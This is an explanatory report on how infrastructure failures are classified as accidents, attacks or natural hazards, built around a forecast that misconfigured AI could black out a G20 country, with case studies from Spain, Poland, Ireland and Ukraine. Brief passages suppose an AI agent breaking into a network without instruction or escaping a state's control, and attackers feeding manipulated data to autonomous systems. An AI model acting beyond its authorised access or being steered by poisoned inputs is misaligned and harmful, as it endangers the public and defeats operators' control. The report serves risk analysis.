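# Accidental AI failure, cyberattack and natural hazard as causes of infrastructure breakdown

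## What counts as an accident, an attack and a natural hazard

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country, such as electricity, water, telecoms, transport and payments. These systems can fail when storms bring down power lines, thieves cut telephone cables, technicians install faulty updates or hackers break into control rooms. People usually sort such causes into accidents, attacks and natural hazards. Some analysts have recently begun to warn that a misconfigured artificial intelligence (AI) system could shut down a country's power or transport without any attacker, a cause that does not fit neatly into these categories. Whether this is a new kind of risk or an old one with a new component depends a good deal on how the categories are defined, and official bodies define them differently.

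### Basic terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards for the US government. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) uses "critical" to describe systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This includes a national high-voltage grid but not the wiring of one office building.

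Much of this infrastructure consists of cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical equipment. In an electrical substation, for instance, a digital relay measures the current on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the current is too high. Cyber-physical systems include what engineers call operational technology, the control systems of plants and grids.

A misconfiguration is a setting, permission, parameter or update that makes a working system behave in a way its operator did not want. Suppose a technician sets the limit on a power line's protective relay to 400 amperes, when the line can safely carry 900. The relay works correctly, but on the first cold evening, when the current rises above 400 amperes, it disconnects a healthy line.

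Engineers describe such an event as a chain. The fault is the underlying cause (the wrong number), the error is the incorrect state it produces (the relay registers an overload that does not exist), and the failure is the loss of service (the line goes dead). A fault can cause no harm for years if the current never reaches 400 amperes. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) takes this chain from the security engineer Ross Anderson. It also gives the usage of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, for whom every failure is a fault but some faults are not failures. Its example is a power cut, which is a failure of the main grid but only a fault for a system that draws its electricity from the grid.

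In safety engineering, a "hazard" is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to an accident, such as a substation on low ground beside a rising river. Disaster planners use the word for the flood itself. "Natural hazard" is the clearer term for this second meaning, and refers to a storm, flood, earthquake or other natural event that damages or disables a system.

NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system. The harm need not be intended, so a hurricane approaching a telephone exchange is a threat, and so is a tired technician with administrator rights. People usually use the word only for those who mean harm, which makes it easy to write a threat model (a structured account of what could make a system fail, how likely each cause is and what it would do) that lists only attackers.

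Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. NIST leaves open how to combine them, and the simplest way is to multiply. Suppose a flood has a 1-in-50 chance each year of cutting off 100,000 telephone users for 10 hours. Harm of this kind has a convenient unit, the user hour lost, which is the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in hours. Then:

expected loss per year = 0.02 × 100,000 × 10 = 20,000 user hours

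An outage that cuts off 2,000 users for 10 hours every year gives the same figure, though few governments would treat the two alike.

### Two official lists of causes

NIST sorts the sources of threats into four types. An adversarial source is a person, group, organisation or state that attacks, whether by computer or physically. An accidental source is someone who makes a mistake during ordinary work, through action or omission. Structural sources are failures of things the organisation controls, such as its hardware, software or server-room cooling. Environmental sources are beyond the organisation's control and include man-made disasters and accidents as well as natural ones.

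An adversarial cause is a person or group that means to do harm and chooses its actions to get past defences. NIST asks assessors to rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, none of which a natural hazard has. Adversaries also change their timing, target or method when they meet a safeguard, which NIST calls threat shifting. Human error, equipment or software failure and natural hazards are all non-adversarial causes.

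The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) has a more practical need for categories, since it collects reports of major telecoms outages from national authorities and wants a cause for each. ENISA's *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (2021), which takes its initials from the European Electronic Communications Code, defines the root cause as the event or factor that triggered the incident. The main categories are:

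- human errors, such as an employee's slip in a maintenance procedure;
- system failures, which include flaws in manuals, procedures and policies as well as broken hardware and software;
- natural phenomena, from earthquakes and pandemics down to squirrels that damage a cable;
- malicious actions, such as arson by employees, hacking and vandalism.

ENISA adds a further label, third-party failure, for causes outside the provider's direct control. Authorities use it together with one of the four.

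The two lists' headings appear to match, but the lists classify some ordinary incidents differently. When a road-builder's excavator cuts a telephone cable, ENISA records a human error by a third party. NIST's list puts the same incident under "environmental", alongside hurricanes, because the accident was beyond the telephone company's control. When a diesel generator fails because the provider left it out of its maintenance programme, ENISA records a system failure, but the incident would also fit NIST's definition of human error, which includes errors of omission.

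The faulty update is harder to place than either, and it is also the closest case to a misconfigured AI system. A technician installing the wrong version fits NIST's accidental type, while a bug in the right version is a structural source. Often both apply, because the vendor shipped a bug and the operator skipped the trial run. The *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018) of the NIS Cooperation Group, a body made up of EU governments, the European Commission and ENISA, gives the example of a software update that disables a power plant's control systems and blacks out much of the country. It classifies this as a system failure but adds the label "maintenance error". That is odd, because the taxonomy defines its categories as mutually exclusive and human error as a case where the system worked correctly but somebody used it wrongly.

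ENISA's statistics divide faulty software changes and updates between two headings. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) lists 183 million user hours lost to them in 2024 under system failures and another 341 million under human errors, so a reader who looks up only one heading will underestimate the harm they cause.

The European bodies also disagree about how far back to trace a cause. Naydenov and colleagues describe a storm that tears down power equipment and cuts cables, so the electricity fails, the backup batteries run flat and the telephones stop working. They classify the root cause as natural. The NIS Cooperation Group classifies a similar case, a mobile network that loses service in a regional power cut, as a third-party failure without asking what caused the cut.

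### Malice and intent

These lists do not separate whether people meant to do what they did from whether they meant harm. ENISA defines malicious actions as incidents caused by "a deliberate act", although its examples all involve sabotage, crime or vandalism. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2010) divides what people do into inadvertent actions, deliberate actions and inaction. A saboteur and an engineer who takes a shortcut both act deliberately, so the word "deliberate" alone does not distinguish them.

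*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr (2004), classifies every fault from eight viewpoints, including whether it is natural or human-made, whether it is in hardware or software, and whether it is permanent or temporary. Two of the viewpoints, objective and intent, concern the state of mind of whoever introduced the fault. The objective is malicious if that person wanted to cause harm and non-malicious otherwise. The intent is deliberate if the fault resulted from a decision and non-deliberate if the person was unaware of it. A fault cannot be both malicious and non-deliberate, because a person who introduces a fault to cause harm is aware of doing so.

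A fault can be deliberate without being malicious. For example, an engineer at a grid company has to load new settings into forty relays before a holiday weekend. She knows the procedure requires a day of laboratory tests on one relay first, but she skips them because she has loaded similar settings a dozen times without trouble. One value is wrong, all forty relays open their breakers, and the region loses power. Skipping the tests was a deliberate fault because she chose to do it, but it was non-malicious because she didn't mean to cause harm. If she also mistyped the value, that is a separate, non-deliberate fault.

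"Human error" is a poor description of what she did, because the typing mistake and the skipped test call for different kinds of prevention. A clearer screen might have helped her catch the typing mistake, but addressing the skipped test calls for a more realistic schedule or software that blocks untested settings. Avizienis and his co-authors trace deliberate, non-malicious design faults largely to such trade-offs, where developers give something up for performance, convenience or cost.

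"Non-malicious" is useful only for failures that people bring about. A storm is non-malicious too, but saying so tells nobody anything.

### Safety and security

The distinction between malicious and non-malicious causes roughly matches the division between security engineers, who protect systems against an intelligent opponent, and safety engineers, who protect them against unintended failure. Mühlberg (2022) explains in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* that safety work controls recognised hazards, mostly environmental conditions and human error, which engineers expect to stay within certain limits, while an attacker looks for ways to act outside those limits.

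Two of Mühlberg's cases show the difference between an accident and an attack. On 3 April 2022, the main Dutch railway operator stopped its trains nationwide because, it said, the IT system that produces up-to-date schedules for trains and staff had failed. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders spent months studying the power companies' networks and collecting operators' passwords before they cut off electricity to 230,000 residents.

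Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make the same distinction for AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. They define AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

A message *m* that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy channel illustrates the difference between an accident and an attack. Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives, and if his result differs from *S*, he knows that something went wrong in transit. This fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum to match her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice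 needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Similarly, when a substation sends messages to a control room, a check that catches nearly every accidental corruption may offer no protection against a person who knows how it works.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under "safety". Ludvigsen and Nagaraja object to the distinction itself. They argue that safety and security are converging and that few failures now belong to only one of them. In their view, a data leak concerns only security unless it indirectly causes physical harm, a physical breakdown unrelated to software concerns only safety, and nearly everything else involves both.

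They were recommending provisions for a European law on cybersecurity, and their case is good for that purpose. A manufacturer that leaves a controller unpatched exposes its customers to both crashes and intruders, so a legislator has little reason to write separate rules for the two. Lin and colleagues concede much of this. In their examples, an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, and an AI system that checks its inputs poorly is easier to manipulate.

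But the objection is about the properties of systems, and it has less force against a classification of causes. If a technician leaves the factory password on a relay and a criminal uses it to black out a town, an investigator can record the technician's lapse as a non-malicious cause and the criminal's act as a malicious one. The classification does depend on a person's purpose, so it would be harder to apply to an AI agent that broke into a network without anyone's instruction.

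### One power cut, several causes

NIST notes that very different sources can produce the same event. For example, a server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack (a flood of bogus traffic), a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. A regional power cut can also have different causes. The table classifies such a power cut from the standpoint of the company that runs the regional grid. It uses ENISA's categories, which were written for telecoms but can be applied to power grids without much difficulty.

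| What cut the power | NIST threat source | ENISA root cause | Objective and intent (2004 taxonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens the breakers remotely | Adversarial | Malicious action | Malicious, deliberate |
| An operator opens the wrong breakers by mistake | Accidental | Human error | Non-malicious, non-deliberate |
| An engineer skips a test and loads bad settings | Accidental | Human error | Non-malicious, deliberate |
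| A bug in the control software disconnects the lines | Structural | System failure | Non-malicious, usually non-deliberate |
| Worn insulation gives way in a transformer | Structural | System failure | Neither applies |
| A storm brings down the transmission lines | Environmental | Natural phenomenon | Neither applies |
| A neighbouring grid collapses and pulls this one down | Environmental | The neighbour's root cause, plus third-party failure | Depends on what happened next door |

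For a hospital or telephone company in the region, all of these power cuts count as environmental on NIST's list, even the one an intruder caused, because the failure began in someone else's equipment.

The table has no separate row for an AI controller that disconnects the region because of a wrong parameter. If somebody mistyped the parameter, the case goes in the same row as the operator who opened the wrong breakers. If somebody knew that the controller needed a trial run and skipped it, the case goes in the same row as the engineer. If the software already had the flaw when it was delivered, the case counts as an ordinary software bug.

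## Why analysts call the AI risk non-malicious

Much of the recent concern about misconfigured AI goes back to one forecast by Gartner, a US technology research and advisory company. On 12 February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI in a cyber-physical system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster says that the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than from hackers or natural disasters. He is describing a non-malicious cause, although the press release does not use that word.

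Gartner gives the example of a power grid, where operators must constantly balance generation and consumption. It says that modern grids rely on AI to do this. A misconfigured predictive model could mistake demand for instability, and might then isolate part of the grid or disconnect customers across a region or even a country, although the grid was healthy. This could happen only if nobody had to approve the disconnection and no other safeguard blocked it, and Gartner discusses neither condition.

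Gartner makes three main recommendations to chief information security officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computer security:

- an override mode, or "kill switch", with which authorised operators can suspend automated control and act themselves;
- a digital twin, which is a full-scale simulation of the real system on which engineers can try out updates and new settings before they deploy them;
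- real-time monitoring of changes to the AI, with a rollback mechanism that restores the earlier version when a change goes wrong.

Gartner also wants these executives to ensure that countries create national AI incident response teams, which is more than any one company could do.

### The argument and its gaps

Gartner does not set out its reasoning step by step, but the release and the commentary on it suggest this argument:

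1. AI is gaining control of physical systems.
2. A small change to an AI system's settings can have effects that nobody predicts.
3. An error of this kind can spread through a country's infrastructure.
4. Therefore, AI could shut down a country's infrastructure without any attacker.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Gartner (2025) reported that 94% of chief information officers at power companies and utilities planned to increase their spending on AI that year, by 38.3% on average. It also predicted that 40% of power companies and utilities would have "AI-driven operators" in their control rooms by 2027. But planned spending doesn't show that AI controls anything, and the 40% figure is another forecast.

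Government agencies reported more modest use of AI in January 2024, when they assessed 16 infrastructure sectors for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, they found that companies used AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. Adoption was relatively low in forecasting and optimisation, the kind of work the model in Gartner's grid example does. However, most of the assessments found that adoption was rising, and all of them are now more than two years old.

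*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes small pre-trained models that run on some local controllers and balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Its examples at the supervisory levels above them are models that detect faults, predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) that AI becomes part of the control system as soon as it influences a physical process, even indirectly. On his definition, the first premise is already true in many places, but where the AI only gives advice, an operator can still reject it.

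To support the second premise, Voster compares AI models to "black boxes" and says that even developers cannot always predict the effect of a small configuration change. Gogia's examples include a badly tuned threshold, a smoothing algorithm that filters out weak signals and a change in the scale of sensor readings. If an engineer wants a grid model to treat a frequency deviation of 0.5 hertz as instability but types 0.05, the model may mistake ordinary fluctuations for an emergency.

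The same typing mistake would cause the same trouble in a simple relay with no AI. But an engineer checking the relay can read the number and work out what the relay will do, while nobody can do this reliably for a large model that has learned its behaviour from data. So the premise is more convincing for a change to a model's inputs or training than for Voster's misplaced decimal.

The third premise has the least support. CISA warns that tighter coupling between automated actions raises the risk of cascading failure, in which one breakdown sets off another. It adds that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. These are reasons to expect an error to spread beyond one machine, but they don't show that it would spread across a country. CybersecAsia quotes Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security company Keeper Security, as saying that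 a single misconfiguration can cascade when a company manages its automated accounts poorly. If he is right, operators could contain many AI errors by restricting those accounts and dividing up their networks, without changing the AI.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that such an outage could happen. An IT failure that stopped Dutch trains nationwide in 2022 had already shown that infrastructure can fail without AI or an attacker. Gartner claims that AI will cause a national failure by 2028, but nothing in the argument supports that date. Reuters, in a German-language report on the forecast, made the more defensible claim that misconfigured AI "could" paralyse a G20 country's infrastructure.

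Gartner's public text gives no method or probability, so readers cannot tell whether its analysts think the event is slightly more likely than not or nearly certain. It also doesn't define AI or say how much infrastructure has to fail, or for how long, to count as a shutdown. CISA's broad definition of AI includes some conventional control programs, such as ladder logic, a simple rule-based way to program industrial controllers. Under that definition, a blackout caused by one badly written rule would fulfil the forecast, but it would not if "AI" meant only systems that learn from data. People could therefore dispute whether almost any large outage involving software fulfilled the forecast.

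Gartner also sells advice to the security chiefs it addresses, and the press release directs them to a report for clients and to Gartner's security conferences. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the confident wording, but it does not explain why Gartner warned of an accident, because the company sells advice about attacks too. In Gartner (2021), Voster commented on a forecast that by 2025 attackers would have used operational technology to harm or kill people. That release also gave a date but no probability. The report behind the 2026 forecast, which Voster wrote with Katell Thielemann, also warns that attackers will use AI to find and exploit weaknesses, according to *Gartner® Predicts 2026*, a page where the security vendor Cyolo offers the report.

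According to a summary of Network World's article *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own*, some consultants expect the failure "much sooner" than 2028. None of the people quoted in the article gives an earlier date, and several of them advise companies on technology or security for a living. Some of their worries also go beyond misconfiguration. Matt Morris, founder of Ghostline Strategies, describes an AI system monitoring a pressure valve whose normal readings slowly drift. The system might dismiss the drift as noise, where an experienced manager would recognise a warning. Nobody in his example has entered a wrong setting, and Gartner does not say whether its forecast covers such a failure.

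### Reasons for the label

One reason to stress that no attacker is necessary is that attacks get more attention than accidents. In its 2025 release, Gartner presented AI in control rooms as a way to reduce human error that would also create new security vulnerabilities. The 2026 forecast adds that AI can cause accidents as well as prevent them. Even so, Gartner (2026) reported in August 2026 that companies in its quarterly survey ranked AI's ability to discover software vulnerabilities as the top emerging risk.

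Attackers deserve attention, but some of the fear may be excessive. Gartner's *The U.S. Warns of PLC Cyberattacks; Update Your CPS Security Posture Now* (2026) urged security chiefs to act immediately on a government warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers in US infrastructure. However, Thielemann told a Gartner conference in June 2026 not to panic about AI-powered attacks on industrial equipment, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes her as saying that "this nightmare scenario" had not happened yet.

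The contrast with hackers can also be overstated. The journalist Ramesh, in *A misconfigured AI could trigger infrastructure collapse*, writes that misconfigured AI could shut down an advanced economy's critical infrastructure, which hackers have tried and failed to do. Whether they have failed depends on what counts as a shutdown, which Gartner does not define. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline in the United States halted its pipeline as a precaution after criminals attacked its IT systems.

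The label also affects who has to answer for a failure. A power company can present itself as a victim if a hostile state blacks out a city, but less easily if its own staff caused the blackout by loading untested settings. CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and equipment. Bob Wilson, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, told Network World that companies should treat AI as a potential "accidental insider threat" and control who can change its settings, how staff test the changes and how quickly they can reverse them.

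Voster focuses on a well-intentioned engineer, but executives usually decide whether to buy an AI system and how quickly to introduce it. Flavio Villanustre, chief information security officer at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Network World that board members who rush to adopt industrial AI are not evil, "just incredibly reckless".

A third, practical reason is that accidents and attacks call for partly different controls. A firewall does not stop an authorised engineer from entering the wrong number, but testing the change on a digital twin might catch the mistake. In 2021 Gartner advised operators to separate networks and scan USB sticks, but its recommendations for misconfigured AI include neither step. The two sets of advice overlap in places. Gartner's 2021 advice also told operators to install only patches that the equipment manufacturer had approved, which helps against faulty updates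 as well as intruders.

An override mode can help whatever the cause of the failure, though it also gives an intruder one more control to seize. It depends on people who can run the equipment without AI, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. A power company that installs a kill switch but stops practising manual operation may be unable to maintain the electricity supply after its staff turn the AI off.

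The label can also matter for insurance. Many cyber insurance policies distinguish a security failure, such as an intrusion or malicious software, from a system failure, which is an unplanned outage not caused by an attack. Terms vary, and a policy may cover system failures only as an optional extra or up to a lower limit. A utility insured only against security failures could lose a week's revenue to a faulty AI update and be unable to claim for it. Gartner does not mention insurance in its release, so insurance is not a known motive for the forecast.

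### Negligence and hidden attackers

People can be at fault for an AI failure without meaning any harm, just as a driver can be at fault for a crash caused by reading a text message. An engineer who skips the tests on forty relays is at fault in this way, and so is a manager who leaves her no time to do them. Critics could still object that "non-malicious" sounds like an excuse, since a company whose AI has blacked out a city would rather talk about its engineer's good intentions than about the trial run it cancelled to save money. Investigators can avoid this problem by recording who knew about the risk, and what they did about it, alongside the finding that nobody meant harm.

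A harder objection to answer is that an attacker may be behind a failure labelled non-malicious. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, predicts in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers will manipulate the data that autonomous systems receive, so that the AI takes harmful actions while working as designed. To the operator, this could look like a badly configured model. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raises a mixed case in Axios' *The Big One* (2026). A state that had maliciously broken into food or water systems might cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent.

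In Gartner's defence, it claims only that an outage can happen without an attacker, and attackers could still exploit the same weaknesses. Some of its controls also work in both cases, since an operator can roll back a bad setting no matter who entered it. This is a good answer for prevention, but less so for investigations. An engineer who finds a wrong setting after a blackout still has to find out who entered it and why before calling the failure non-malicious.

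### How governments classify the risk

Two years before Gartner's forecast, DHS's 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners divided AI risks into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. ClearanceJobs describes these failures more fully as deficiencies in the planning, structure, implementation or execution of an AI tool that lead to malfunctions or other unintended consequences. This category covers accidental failures such as Gartner's misconfigured grid model. It also includes a flaw that the developer built in years earlier, which NIST's list would classify separately from an engineer's typing mistake.

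DHS used the same three categories again in a November 2024 framework on who is responsible for AI in infrastructure. A summary by the law firm Alston & Bird introduces all three as "attack vectors and vulnerabilities", which is an odd description of a design failure and shows how easily writers use the language of attack for other kinds of failure.

In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners list ten risks of AI in operational technology without sorting them by intent. Only one is specifically about cybersecurity, and another, poor data quality, mentions attackers in passing. The other eight can arise without an attacker, and include models that become less accurate as conditions change, false alarms that distract operators, and plausible but false answers. This balance is notable because the nine agencies that issued the guidance work mainly on cybersecurity, intelligence or law enforcement.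 Misconfiguration is not listed separately, but several of the listed risks could contribute to it or make it harder to diagnose.

The agencies tell operators to plan for both malicious activity against an AI system and failure of the system itself. They recommend testing AI away from live equipment, monitoring it in use and keeping a way to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Much of Gartner's advice was therefore already public two months before its forecast, though the agencies did not predict a national shutdown. They go further than Gartner on one point, advising that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Their guidance is voluntary, however.

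NIST is planning its own guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. In a concept note for that work, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) begin by asking whether an AI system is worthy of trust, and mention safety, security and reliability together. An AI controller that blacks out a region would not be worthy of trust, whether an intruder or a careless engineer had changed its settings.

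## How accidents, attacks and natural hazards differ in the way they cause failure

Accidents, attacks and natural hazards can cause the same power cut, but they differ in how they reach the equipment, and sometimes in what happens while people try to repair it. The table compares them on six properties.

| Property | Accident | Attack | Natural hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | None: the failure starts where the mistake or defect is | The attacker picks from the systems within reach | None, but exposed equipment suffers most |
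| Choice of moment | None, though maintenance and unusual conditions make accidents likelier | The attacker can wait for a bad moment | None, though storms have seasons |
| Adaptation to defences | None | The attacker tries another way when one fails | None |
| Spread | Along physical connections, and to every copy with the same defect | To every system that the same method can defeat | Across the area the hazard hits |
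| Warning | Often only signs that nobody recognises | Signs that the attacker tries to hide | Days for a storm, almost none for an earthquake |
| Recovery | Often quick if nothing has broken | The attacker may obstruct repairs | Slow if the damage is widespread |

Only attackers choose their targets and timing or adapt to defences. But accidents and natural hazards often come at bad moments too, because engineers make many of their mistakes during maintenance and winter storms arrive when households need heat. Attackers' choice of targets is also limited, because they can only damage systems they can get into.

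Spread, warning and recovery depend on the equipment as well as on the cause. Spread matters most to anyone who relies on backups.

### Why backup copies help against some causes more than others

Engineers protect important equipment with redundancy, which means installing several copies so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose a substation has three identical controllers, any one of which can do the job, and each has a probability of 0.01 of failing in a given year. For simplicity, suppose also that a failed controller stays out of service until the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is:

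0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason, and it makes backups ineffective. If three controllers failed independently, all three might fail together once in a million years. But they probably run the same software, and they may share a room, a power supply and a maintenance contractor.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It divides each controller's failures into those that affect it alone and those that take out every copy together. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. If a tenth of failures share a cause, β is 0.1, and the calculation becomes:

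- probability of a shared failure = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- probability that one controller fails on its own = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- probability that all three fail ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The substation now loses all its controllers about once in a thousand years, a thousand times as often as before. Nearly all the risk comes from shared failures, so a fourth identical controller would make almost no difference. Halving β would halve the risk. Engineers can reduce β by buying controllers from different makers, putting them in different buildings and updating them on different days.

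This crude model assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, and β is hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare. But it explains why the same three controllers can protect very well against one cause and very little against another.

β is low for worn-out parts, so redundancy works well against them. For natural hazards, β depends mostly on distance. One flood can disable three controllers in the same basement, but it will rarely reach three in different towns. For attacks, β is close to 1, because a stolen password or software flaw that defeats one controller also defeats the other two if they are identical. The probability of losing all three is then nearly the same as the probability of losing one. An operator can make losing all three less likely by giving each controller its own password or by cutting the network connections between them, but not by adding more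 copies.

Like an attack, a faulty update that a vendor sends to every copy at once has a β close to 1. In July 2024, for example, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. A wrong parameter in an AI model would also have a β close to 1 if a grid company had copied the model to all its substations.

A faulty update differs from a cyberattack in timing and adaptation. The vendor releases it on its own schedule and doesn't wait for the coldest night of the year, as an attacker might. The fault also doesn't change when a test catches it, so operators can protect themselves by installing the update on one controller first and waiting a week. This precaution works less well against an intruder who has tampered with the update, because the intruder can program it to do nothing until all three controllers are running it.

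### Three recent events and an older attack

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a well-documented example of a large accident. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) identifies several causes. None was an attack, and none was enough to cause the blackout by itself.

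The main problem was excess voltage. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when their output fell, they did less to hold the voltage down. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, the level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect.

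Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's 472-page report, describes a collapse that took less than 90 seconds:

1. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.
2. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected itself because the voltage was too high, which removed 355 megawatts of generation.
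3. Over the next 21 seconds, plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnected. Each loss pushed the voltage higher for the plants that were still running.
4. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. Five seconds later they lost their last link to France.

Automatic systems disconnected customers as intended, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting demand helps in a shortage but does not correct excess voltage, and it may raise the voltage further because lightly loaded lines run at higher voltages.

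This was partly a common-cause failure because the wind and solar plants, though they had many owners, followed the same rule on reactive power. No update or shared software caused it. Some plants had also set their protective equipment to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so they dropped out when the grid needed them.

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturer in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team. At the farms, they got in through firewalls that required only a password, then used factory-default passwords to load corrupted software onto controllers or delete the controllers' files. Distribution companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

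At the large heat plant, the attackers launched a program that destroys data, and security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. This is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. The minister may have been referring to the nearly half a million customers who get heat from the large plant. The Record adds that Russia's Federal Security Service was formally blamed in July 2026 for the main attacks.

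The intruders also reached a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how. They broke into a wind farm and used its router to enter a private mobile network that a distribution company ran for its equipment. There they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They could reach it because somebody had configured the mobile network to let any device on it communicate with any other, which CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. The intruders stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked them with new passwords.

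The example of a natural hazard is Storm Éowyn, which reached the west coast of Ireland early on 24 January 2025. Its peak gust of 184 kilometres an hour was an Irish record, according to *Forecasts for Storm Éowyn* by Magnusson, Duffy and Creagh. ESB Networks, which runs the Republic of Ireland's electricity distribution network, counted more than 10,000 faults in its *Storm Éowyn Review*. Its managing director blamed much of the damage on falling trees, according to the Irish Examiner's *€95m in Storm Éowyn-related costs shows climate action urgency*.

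Nobody in Poland lost electricity or heat, so we can't tell from the Polish case how long an outage lasts when an attack succeeds. The standard example of a successful attack is the one in Ukraine in December 2015, when intruders opened circuit breakers remotely. Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, call the result the first power outage caused by a cyberattack and say it lasted six hours.

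The table compares the four events. The Iberian figures are from Power Magazine, the Irish ones from ESB Networks and the Irish Examiner, and the number of Ukrainians affected from Mühlberg.

| Event | Trigger | Who lost supply | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Rising voltage disconnected one group of generators after another | More than 50 million people | Up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Operators restarted power plants and brought in electricity from France and Morocco |
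| Poland, December 2025 | Intruders disabled controllers and communications equipment | Nobody | A short stoppage at the smaller heat plant | Plant staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups of their programs |
| Ireland, January 2025 | Wind and falling trees damaged the network | 768,000 customers at the peak | Three days or less for 90% of customers, up to 18 days for some | Crews totalling 3,200 people repaired the network |
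| Ukraine, December 2015 | Intruders opened circuit breakers | About 230,000 residents | Six hours | Engineers went to substations and closed breakers by hand |

The Irish and Iberian numbers are not directly comparable, because the Irish figure of 768,000 counts customers, and a customer can be a whole household, a farm or a business. The number of people who lost power in Ireland must have been higher. Even so, the Iberian accident affected far more people than the storm or either attack, though the storm left some people without electricity for much longer.

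### How well the six properties fit these events

The attacks differ most clearly from the other events in that the attackers adapted. After security software blocked the data-destroying program at the large Polish plant, the attackers tried a slightly different version the same day, which also failed. At the smaller plant, they could not log in to the firewall, failed again three days later, and scanned the internal network for other ways to proceed. Automatic defences also failed to stop the Iberian blackout, but only because their designers had prepared for a different problem.

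It is less clear how deliberately the attackers chose their targets. CERT Polska calls the manufacturer an opportunistic target with no link to the other victims. Its firewall had once been vulnerable, and someone had already published the stolen configuration on a criminal forum. At the farms, the attackers appear to have partly automated the damage and worked through devices in order of network address. They had chosen to attack the energy sector, but within it they seem to have attacked much of what they could reach.

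The Polish attacks came just before New Year's Eve, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska points this out but does not claim that the attackers chose the date for that reason. The Iberian blackout was an accident, so nobody chose its timing, but the timing had a physical explanation. It happened on a mild, sunny spring day. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, explains that high voltages are most common when transmission lines carry little power, as they do on sunny days when local solar panels meet much of the demand.

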